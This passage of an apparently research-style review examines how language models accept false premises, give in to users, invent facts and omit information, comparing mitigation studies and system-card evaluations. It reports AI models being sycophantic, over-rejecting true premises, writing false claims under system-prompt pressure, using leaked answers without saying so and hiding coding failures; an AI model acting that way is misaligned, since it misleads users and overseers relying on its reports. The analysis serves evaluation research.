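Adding that option would probably reduce over-correction, but the model would also accept some false premises. If a user asks about a medicine that doesn't exist, there is probably no document saying it doesn't exist, and the lack of any mention may be the best evidence available.

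Some of the "true" labels are also doubtful. In one Cancer-Myth question, an oncologist has advised a pregnant woman with breast cancer to end the pregnancy, and the family asks about surrogacy. The annotator recorded the presupposition as "terminating the pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment". This wording turns advice to one patient into a general rule, which a checker could reasonably reject. The 32.8% may therefore make Gemini look worse than it is.

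### How often are premises false?

Whether a stricter method is worthwhile depends on how many users are mistaken. Suppose a lenient method scores 2.0 on false premises and 4.8 on true ones, while a strict method scores 4.5 and 3.5. If 13% of questions have a false premise, their averages are:

> Lenient: 0.13 × 2.0 + 0.87 × 4.8 = 4.44
>
> Strict: 0.13 × 4.5 + 0.87 × 3.5 = 3.63

Compared with the lenient method, the strict method gains 2.5 points on each false premise and loses 1.3 on each true one. The two methods tie when 2.5*p* = 1.3(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of false premises. This gives *p* = 1.3/3.8, or about 34%. Below that share, the lenient method is better.

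The 13% comes from 100 questions in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. With so few questions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. Two earlier estimates for natural questions were 21% and 25%, still below the tie. The labels are also uncertain. Two annotators agreed on 85% of the questions, but they would have agreed on 77% by chance if each had labelled 13% of questions as false-premise at random.

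The sample also contained only messages ending in a question mark, so it would have missed many requests like the one for a literature review about the Tesla Model S. Models are especially likely to leave an error uncorrected in such requests. Wang and colleagues add that false premises may be more common in medicine and law, where users know less.

The average also treats both mistakes as equally harmful. In this example, the strict method would catch up at 13% if a point lost on false premises counted about 3.5 times as much as a point lost on true ones. That weighting could be reasonable for questions about cancer treatment, but it is hard to justify for film trivia.

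### Learning from one-sided corrections

Most of these methods change only the prompt or add a checking step. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B. On Cancer-Myth without documents, the fine-tuned model clearly corrected 89% of false premises, but it also rejected the premise of every question whose premise was true.

The training data probably explains much of this. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its true-premise questions, so the researchers took their ordinary examples from a set of general science questions. This meant every cancer question in training had a false premise, and the model could have learned to object to any question about cancer. On CREPE, where training questions with true and false premises were available from the same forum, fine-tuning did not improve the correction of false premises. Neither result shows what training on a large, well-matched mixture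 of the two kinds of question would do.

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, show in more detail how one-sided corrections can go wrong. They studied a false belief in the model, not in a user's question, by fine-tuning a small model to read "at most *n*" as "less than *n*". The model then wrote its own counting tasks and trained on the solutions that matched an answer key. In the version that worked, a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the code that produced the key.

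Suppose the task is to count the values in the list 3, 7, 9, 12 that are at most 9. Misreading "at most" as "less than" gives two, but the correct answer is three, so the model learns to include the 9. If the list is 3, 7, 12, both readings give two. The model needs examples like this to learn that it shouldn't simply count one more value, but the limit was missing from the list in only 4 of the 10,924 such tasks it wrote.

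After three rounds of training, accuracy on the tasks that exposed the misreading rose from 3–5% to 23–58% across four runs. But on lists that did not contain the limit itself, the model more often counted the next value above it, in one sample including 17 among the prices that are "at most 16". Such overcounts rose from 1–7% of answers to 18–38%. In the run that continued for six rounds, accuracy on the tasks that exposed the misreading reached 88%, while correct answers on 50 lists without the limit fell from 37 to 23.

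Chauhan and colleagues can't be certain that the one-sided examples caused the new error, because the training also kept any solution whose final answer was right, including some that reached it through bad reasoning. An attempt to add the missing examples failed because the model didn't follow the request and kept writing lists that contained the limit. Still, a false-premise test that includes only the cases a model used to get wrong can't detect damage to the cases it used to get right.

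### Resisting the user and resisting evidence

Training against sycophancy has a similar problem, because users who object are sometimes right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, in which the user suggested the correct answer but added "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned to disagree with users' errors accepted the suggestion 27% to 47% of the time. Models without this fine-tuning that were told to think step by step accepted it 61% to 75% of the time. The test did not include such models with ordinary prompts.

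Refusing such a suggestion can be rational, since the user gives no evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the effects of pressure and evidence separately. (They are a different group from the one that tested models on misdescribed pictures.) When the model answered correctly, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When the model answered incorrectly, it received a note supporting the correct answer. A model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second, which the researchers call rational updating.

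Four open-weight models were trained to resist pressure, to follow evidence, or to do both. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points.

| Test set | Trained against pressure: gives in | Trained against pressure: updates | Trained on both: gives in | Trained on both: updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
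| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (maths) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, training against pressure alone worsened updating far more than it improved resistance. On PopQA it improved both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Across the four models, this training reduced giving in on 12 of the 16 combinations of model and test set, but in nine of those 12 it also worsened updating on at least one measure.

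The researchers also found that many of the same neurons and attention heads contributed to both behaviours. Some of this overlap may be because they compared each behaviour with a conversation that had no follow-up message, so any neuron or head that responds to a follow-up could appear in both sets.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found the same link in frontier models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026). They added a suggested answer to multiple-choice questions and attributed it either to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as an expert or a textbook. In half the cases, the model had been wrong and the suggestion was right. Claude Opus 5 looked much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5 because it adopted the user's suggestion less often (21% of the time, compared with 78%), but it also adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion less often (27%, compared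 with 98%).

That comparison could simply reflect how confident each model was in its first answer, so the researchers also tested attempts to reduce sycophancy within a single model. System prompts that warned only about the user made models less willing to follow other sources as well as the user, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models).

To look for a shared cause, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two small open-weight models, choosing weights that seemed to support sycophancy. The models then gave in to users less, but they also corrected their own errors less often when a reliable source supplied the answer. Their general abilities remained close to normal. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they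 repeated the original search with different examples. The two behaviours therefore seem to share part of their mechanism but not all of it, which fits the earlier finding that researchers can partly separate agreement with a source from agreement with a user.

### When "do not be sycophantic" backfires

Simply telling a model not to be sycophantic is unreliable. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked six models contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a hint that the answer was yes or that it was no. Their score compares how often a model answers yes under each hint:

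> *S* = log<sub>10</sub>(share of yes after a "yes" hint / share of yes after a "no" hint)

If a model answers yes 80% of the time after a "yes" hint and 40% after a "no" hint, *S* is log<sub>10</sub> 2, or about 0.3. A score of zero means the hint makes no difference, and a negative score means the model tends to contradict the user.

The instruction not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. The paper also reports that the instruction made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagree with users too much, although another passage describes Opus as still slightly sycophantic.

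Asking models to reason about the opposite hint worked better. The prompt contained ten worked examples in which the model considered what it would answer if the user had suggested the reverse, and then if the user had suggested nothing. This brought scores close to zero in most models, but Haiku over-corrected further, reaching −0.37 when the hint expressed certainty. At that score, a model answers yes only about 42% as often when the user is certain of yes as when the user is certain of no. These questions have no agreed answers, so the score measures independence from the user's hint, not accuracy.

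### Does rejecting premises lead to invention?

A model that rejects a true premise can also be inventing a fact, for example if it tells the doctor that a patient who took metformin never did. A method that makes a model reject more true premises will therefore usually make it invent more too, unless the model only declines to answer.

The method that asks Gemini whether any assumption in a question is false shows how a model can come to reject true premises. If Gemini answers yes, a second prompt states that the question contains at least one false assumption and asks for an explanation of which. If the first answer was wrong, the second prompt is itself based on a false premise, and Gemini has to invent a mistake in the question to comply.

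A model can also correctly reject a false premise but invent the correction. It might tell the doctor, "She has no allergy. Dr Hall stopped metformin because of liver disease." Wang and colleagues' results hint at how often this happens. When Llama 3 8B listed and fact-checked presuppositions on CREPE without documents, the share of false premises that it ignored or reinforced fell from 69% to 39%. About half of that drop became good corrections, and the other half became answers that scored 2, a grade that covers both unclear and wrong corrections. The judge did not separate the two, so the rate of invented corrections could be anywhere from very low to substantial. Far fewer of Gemini's answers on CREPE received this score.

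### Does learning to abstain help with false premises?

Training a model to abstain might also make it reject more false premises, but the abstention results in the previous section don't show whether it does, because they come from ordinary questions. The effect probably depends on the premise. A model that has learned to abstain when unsure has a good reason to decline a question about who makes a medicine that doesn't exist. It has no such reason to decline the metformin question, because it can be confident about which drug to recommend and still accept the premise about the allergy.

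The closest result comes from Beigi and colleagues, who tested whether resistance to one kind of sycophancy carries over to another. They trained Llama 2 7B to keep its correct answers when users objected, then tested it on questions that included a user's error. The model answered truthfully 35% of the time, compared with about 7% before training and 48% when they trained it to resist both kinds. Resistance therefore transferred to some extent between the two kinds of sycophancy, but the study didn't involve abstention.

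Current scoring could also hide such an effect. For true-premise questions, Wang and colleagues' judge gives a 3 to answers that avoid a normal response or express uncertainty about the question. Without documents, Gemma 4 received a 3 on 53% of the true-premise questions in Syn-QA² and 10% of the false-premise ones. Many of these questions concern obscure facts, so some of the answers may have reflected ignorance of the facts rather than doubt about the premise.

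A direct test would compare a model's answers before and after abstention training. The questions would cover obscure facts, things that do not exist, and false premises that the model can correct when asked directly. Each false premise would need a true counterpart, and graders would need to count refusals, denials and invented corrections separately.

### What warmth training does to errors and agreement

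Some training makes both failures worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and more empathetic. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they had a model rewrite 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer tone with the same content, then fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten replies.

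On questions about facts, misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It was about 12 points when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief. (The abstract's increases of 10 to 30 points are considerably larger than these averages.)

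Warmth therefore increased errors even when the user said nothing false, and increased them further when the user made a mistake. On trivia questions, where a wrong answer is often an invention, errors rose by 4.9 points. But the researchers counted wrong answers, not invented details, so the results don't show how much confabulation contributed. In one example of a misconception, from an Oxford Internet Institute summary (2026), most models confirm that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, while a warmer one may call it "an interesting response".

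The warm tone itself seems to be responsible. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had mostly kept the knowledge they needed. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

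### Methods that improved one side without harming the other

Optimising the prompt on both kinds of question came close to this for Gemini on Cancer-Myth, raising its score on false premises from 2.19 to 3.01 and lowering its score on true ones only from 5.00 to 4.89. Averaged over all the settings for supporting evidence, the optimised prompt and simply asking the question both score about 4.65 when 13% of premises are false, and the prompt would score higher if false premises were more common. On CREPE without documents, however, the prompt raised the score on false premises from 3.86 to 4.30 and lowered the score on true ones from 5.00 to about 4.60, so it would score higher overall only if more than about 47% of questions had a false premise.

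Training on both goals also helped in a study by Ma and colleagues. Their models got better at both resisting pressure and following evidence in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and test set. Ma and colleagues also tried steering the models, and removed the part that the directions for the two behaviours shared. This doubled the number of settings in which models updated more on evidence without giving in more to pressure, from 5 to 10 out of 36, but most settings still failed. It would be useful to test other steering methods for both behaviours, including the one that made MedGemma resist false claims about patients for longer.

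Bhalla and Gligorić checked whether considering the opposite hint makes a model ignore evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model in this check, still changed its answers in response to facts for or against a claim, while the user's confidence alone had almost no effect.

SMART, a method developed by Beigi and colleagues, produced the clearest improvement. It explores many lines of reasoning for each question and rewards both the final answer and the steps that make the model more certain of the correct answer. When users suggested a wrong answer, three small models trained this way answered truthfully 43–50% of the time, up from 7–12% before training. Ordinary fine-tuning against sycophancy reached 20–24%.

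The SMART models also accepted 65% to 80% of users' correct suggestions, about as many as untrained models told to think step by step. The training rewarded correct answers instead of disagreement, which may be why it didn't make the models reject suggestions in general. The study didn't test SMART on questions like the one about metformin, where the false premise isn't the answer to the question.

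## How can one evaluation report all three without one hiding another?

To check whether a fix for one failure has made another worse, a developer needs scores for all three from the same model. A system card, the document in which an AI company describes its tests of a new model, is the obvious public place to look. Two came out in the first week of September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's most capable public model at the time.

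| What a test could cover | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Questions answered from memory | Conversations in which users reported factual errors |
| Invented inputs, such as the contents of a file | A judge model's score | Partly, in a test of false reports about coding work |
| False premises | No separate test | No separate test among the hallucination results |
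| Omissions | A judge model's score, and a test with leaked answers | A test with a broken search tool |

### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic tests for invented facts with the public part of AA-Omniscience, in which models answer questions on 41 topics without web access. It publishes the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, along with a net score, which is the correct share minus the wrong share. Mythos 5.1 has a net score of 0.57.

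The breakdown into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions is much more useful than the net score. A model that gets 75% right and 18% wrong has the same net score, 0.57, as one that gets 60% right, 3% wrong and abstains on the rest, even though the first gives six times as many wrong answers.

The scores for invented inputs and omissions come from an automated audit. Investigator models put the model through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a judge model (the older Mythos 5) scores each session on several dozen traits, giving each trait a score of up to 10. "Input hallucination" means inventing or seriously misrepresenting a file, a tool's output or an earlier message. "Important omissions" means failing to mention facts that the user would clearly find important.

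That second definition is close to the one used here, but Anthropic doesn't describe giving the judge a list of required facts to check. In a study of medical notes, judges without such a list were bad at finding omissions. Mythos 5 is a stronger judge than those, and it may have access to the tested model's actions as well as its answer, so it could do better. The audit results don't include a comparison with human readers that would show whether it does.

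The averages can also hide a change. The judge scores nearly every session on every trait, even when the trait was unlikely to come up. If only one session in 20 gives the model a chance to leave out something important, a two-point change in those sessions moves the average by 0.1. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are often hard to interpret and recommends them mainly for comparing models.

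Another test in the card measures one kind of omission more directly. Anthropic gives the model coding tasks whose solution is already in the files, then checks whether a model that uses the solution tells the user where it came from. Anthropic reports how often the model uses the solution without saying so, first as a share of all tasks and then as a share of the tasks in which it found the solution. The second rate is the better measure of omission, because a model that never finds the solution has nothing to disclose.

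The September card's contents list no test of false premises. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, did list one, separately from its tests of invented facts and invented inputs. The closest test in the September card is MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own stated belief when a user or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) pressures it to. A model could pass MASK and still answer the doctor's question as if the metformin allergy were real.

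### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI has the new model respond to conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error. It measures how often the response contains any error and how often it repeats the reported one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures.

The two-paragraph description omits the number of conversations, who or what judged the responses, and how the judge treated noncommittal answers. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complain that the card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly and cite the hallucination benchmark as one example.

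Even with a full description, this sample would mostly miss two of the three failures, because users can report only the errors they notice. A doctor who wrongly believes the patient has the allergy won't report an answer that agrees with her, and a doctor who never learns about the patient's kidneys won't report that the answer left them out. Invented facts are easier to catch, for example when a user looks up a reference and finds that it doesn't exist.

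The sample may also favour new models. OpenAI chose the conversations because earlier models had failed on them, and a model that has learned a wrong fact will often repeat it. A new model that had learned just as many wrong facts, but different ones, would look better. The effect on the comparison with Sol depends on how many of the reported errors were Sol's own, which the card doesn't specify. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

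Counting the responses that contain any error also favours short answers, as an all-or-nothing reward does in training. If 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.98²⁰), and an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance.

OpenAI deals with the opposite problem elsewhere in the same card. On HealthBench Professional, a test of help for clinicians, longer answers have more chances to meet the grading criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI published both scores and the average length, and could just as easily publish the length of the answers in the hallucination test.

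OpenAI's test with the broken search tool is a neat way to measure omission. The model gets a task that would normally need a web search, and OpenAI checks whether its final message discloses that the tool didn't work. The testers know in advance the one fact the message must include, so nobody has to judge what matters. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. However, the test covers only omissions about the model's own work, so a model that always passes could still leave out important information about a patient's kidneys.

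OpenAI's next two updates, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list the same single hallucination test.

### When the measures move in different directions

The scores didn't rise or fall together between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although we might expect them to if one tendency caused all these failures.

| Measure | Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 |
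|---|---|
| Inventing or misreporting inputs | Less |
| Claiming to have finished work that isn't finished | Less |
| Important omissions | About the same |
| Accepting claims of permission that it can't verify | About the same |
| Correct answers from memory | More |
| Wrong answers from memory | More |
| Contradicting its own belief under pressure | More |

A single "hallucination rate" for this model would have depended almost entirely on which rows it included. That is a good reason to publish separate scores, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the failures than it seems.

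When Mythos 5.1 answered from memory, its net score hardly changed, so it must have gained about one wrong answer for every additional right one. A model would show this pattern if it became more willing to guess when its chance of being right was about even. It would have moved along its trade-off curve, with no change in what it knew or how it retrieved it.

Invented facts and invented inputs are both confabulation, yet their scores moved in opposite directions. If opposite movement proved separate causes, confabulation would be at least two separate failures. That may well be true, since most of the unsupported statements that Ravichander and colleagues traced in summaries came from misreading the source, not from missing knowledge. But then the divisions in the scores don't match the three failures.

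The MASK result is harder still to classify. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a system prompt steered it that way. Its reasoning identified the claim as false, but it complied because it considered the request "low-harm". As in most cases of correction suppression, the cause wasn't missing knowledge. But the model was arguably following an instruction, and it became less sycophantic towards users over the same period.

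Successive models also differ in many ways at once. Anthropic may have trained this one on better examples of reading files, which would lower the rate of invented inputs even if a general tendency to produce complete-looking answers had grown stronger. The tests differ too, since the audit mostly simulates conversations and work with tools, while AA-Omniscience consists of short factual questions. The divergence does rule out the simplest version of the single-cause view, in which one tendency alone determines every score.

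Scores that improve together aren't good evidence of a shared cause either. Astra made fewer factual errors than Sol, made fewer false reports about coding work, and admitted more often that the search tool was broken. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model up to then on nearly every honesty measure. Companies work on many problems between releases, so several scores can improve for unrelated reasons.

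Such improvements may not last either. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relays a report that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests, but doesn't say what it was compared with.

Better evidence would come from running every test on two copies of one model that differ in a single training change. Two such comparisons, each for a different change, could supply the double dissociation that research on model internals has so far lacked. Developers already make comparisons like this when they decide what to put into a training run, but they rarely publish ones that measure all three failures.

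### Four versions of one question

Such a comparison needs a test that keeps everything except the type of failure as similar as possible. The simplest way is to build each item from a single set of facts and ask about those facts in four ways. For the metformin patient, the model would receive the same record each time.

| Version | Request | What the graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | What should I prescribe instead of metformin? | Invented details, missing required facts |
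| False premise | The same, "since it was stopped for her allergy" | Whether the answer goes along with the allergy |
| True premise | The same, "since it was stopped because of her kidneys" | Whether the answer wrongly denies this |
| Full list | The plain question, plus "List every fact in the record that affects the choice" | Invented details, missing required facts |

The true-premise version mentions the kidneys, so it can't also test whether the model would have mentioned them unprompted. Comparing the plain version with the full list shows whether demanding completeness makes a model invent more. When an answer lacks a required fact, the knowledge test can show whether the model could retrieve it.

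The evaluation needs to report a false-alarm rate beside each failure rate, because a model can lower any of the three by overcorrecting. For premise acceptance, this is the rate at which the model rejects true premises. For omission, it is the share of facts the model lists that don't matter to the question. For invention, it is how often the model says the record lacks something that is there. To measure this last rate fairly, the evaluation must include some items where the record does lack the requested information, so that saying so is sometimes correct.

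Experts should list the facts an answer must include before they see any answers, and mark which ones are critical. Some of the false premises should also appear inside longer tasks, such as drafting a referral letter, because models correct far fewer of them there.

All the scores should come from the same model at the same settings. Fortune quotes a disclaimer on OpenAI's launch page for Astra that its evaluation scores are "the maximum at any effort". This is a common way to report abilities, but it would be a poor one for these failures. If a model invents least at high effort and omits least at low effort, publishing the best figure for each would combine results that no user could get at the same time.

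### How large, and how well graded?

Matching the versions also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose a model invents something in 30 of 100 plain answers and in 38 of 100 full lists. If the two sets used different patients, the 8-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose both sets used the same patients, and 10 patients had an invention only in the full list and 2 only in the plain answer. The margin is then about 6.6 points, because patients whose two answers agree no longer add noise. A single rate of 30% still has a margin of 9 points with 100 items, and reducing that margin to 3 points takes about 1,000 items.

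Graders make mistakes too, and an imperfect grader shrinks the differences between models. If a grader detects a share *s* of real omissions and wrongly flags a share *f* of complete answers, a model with a true omission rate *t* will appear to have the rate

> *o* = *ts* + (1 − *t*)*f*

The better of the two enumerate-then-check detectors for medical notes had *s* = 36.9% and *f* = 6.2%. With that grader, a model that omits something in 20% of its answers would appear to do so in 12%, and one that omits something in 40% would appear to do so in 18%, so a doubling would look like an increase of about half. If the grader's error rates are the same on the new answers, the true rate *t* can be calculated from the observed rate *o* with *t* = (*o* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). Developers should therefore publish both *s* and *f*, measured against human graders. Matched items also make grading easier, because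 the grader only has to look for facts that the experts have already written down.

### Three systems with the same score

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, each answer all four versions of 100 items. For simplicity, answers to the two premise versions are scored only on how they treat the premise.

| Faults per 100 answers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: invented detail | 30 | 12 | 4 |
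| Plain: required fact missing | 10 | 18 | 42 |
| False premise: accepted | 16 | 60 | 24 |
| True premise: rejected | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| Full list: invented detail | 38 | 17 | 10 |
| Full list: required fact missing | 6 | 11 | 31 |
| Total faults in 400 answers | 120 | 120 | 120 |

A, B and C tie on a combined score, at 0.30 faults per answer, but their faults are very different. A makes things up and is quick to tell users they are wrong, even when they are right. B rarely objects to anything. C invents very little in its plain answers but leaves out a required fact in 42 of them. A company that measured only invention would rate C the best of the three by a wide margin.

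They would also need different fixes. Asking A for a full list prevents 4 omissions but adds 8 inventions, so it does more harm than good if the two are equally serious. The same instruction prevents 11 omissions and adds 6 inventions for C, but C still misses a required fact in 31 lists. If C can supply most of those facts when asked about them directly, the problem is in how it lists facts, and training it on more medicine won't help much.

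The tie also depends on the mix of questions. The combined score weights the four versions equally, so a quarter of the questions have a false premise, which is probably a larger share than among the questions users ask. The table below gives the expected faults per 100 questions for two other mixes.

| Plain / false premise / true premise / full list | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 13 / 17 / 10 | 33.9 | 28.9 | 36.4 |
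| 30 / 40 / 20 / 10 | 26.8 | 36.2 | 29.3 |

B is the best system for the first group of users and the worst for the second. A developer who publishes a combined score should therefore state the mix used to calculate it and print the separate rates next to it, so that a hospital whose doctors often work from wrong information can recalculate the score for its own mix. If the hospital also counts a missing fact in a plain answer or a full list as three faults, A has the lowest score on the first mix too, with 47.1 against 52.7 for B and 93.0 for C.
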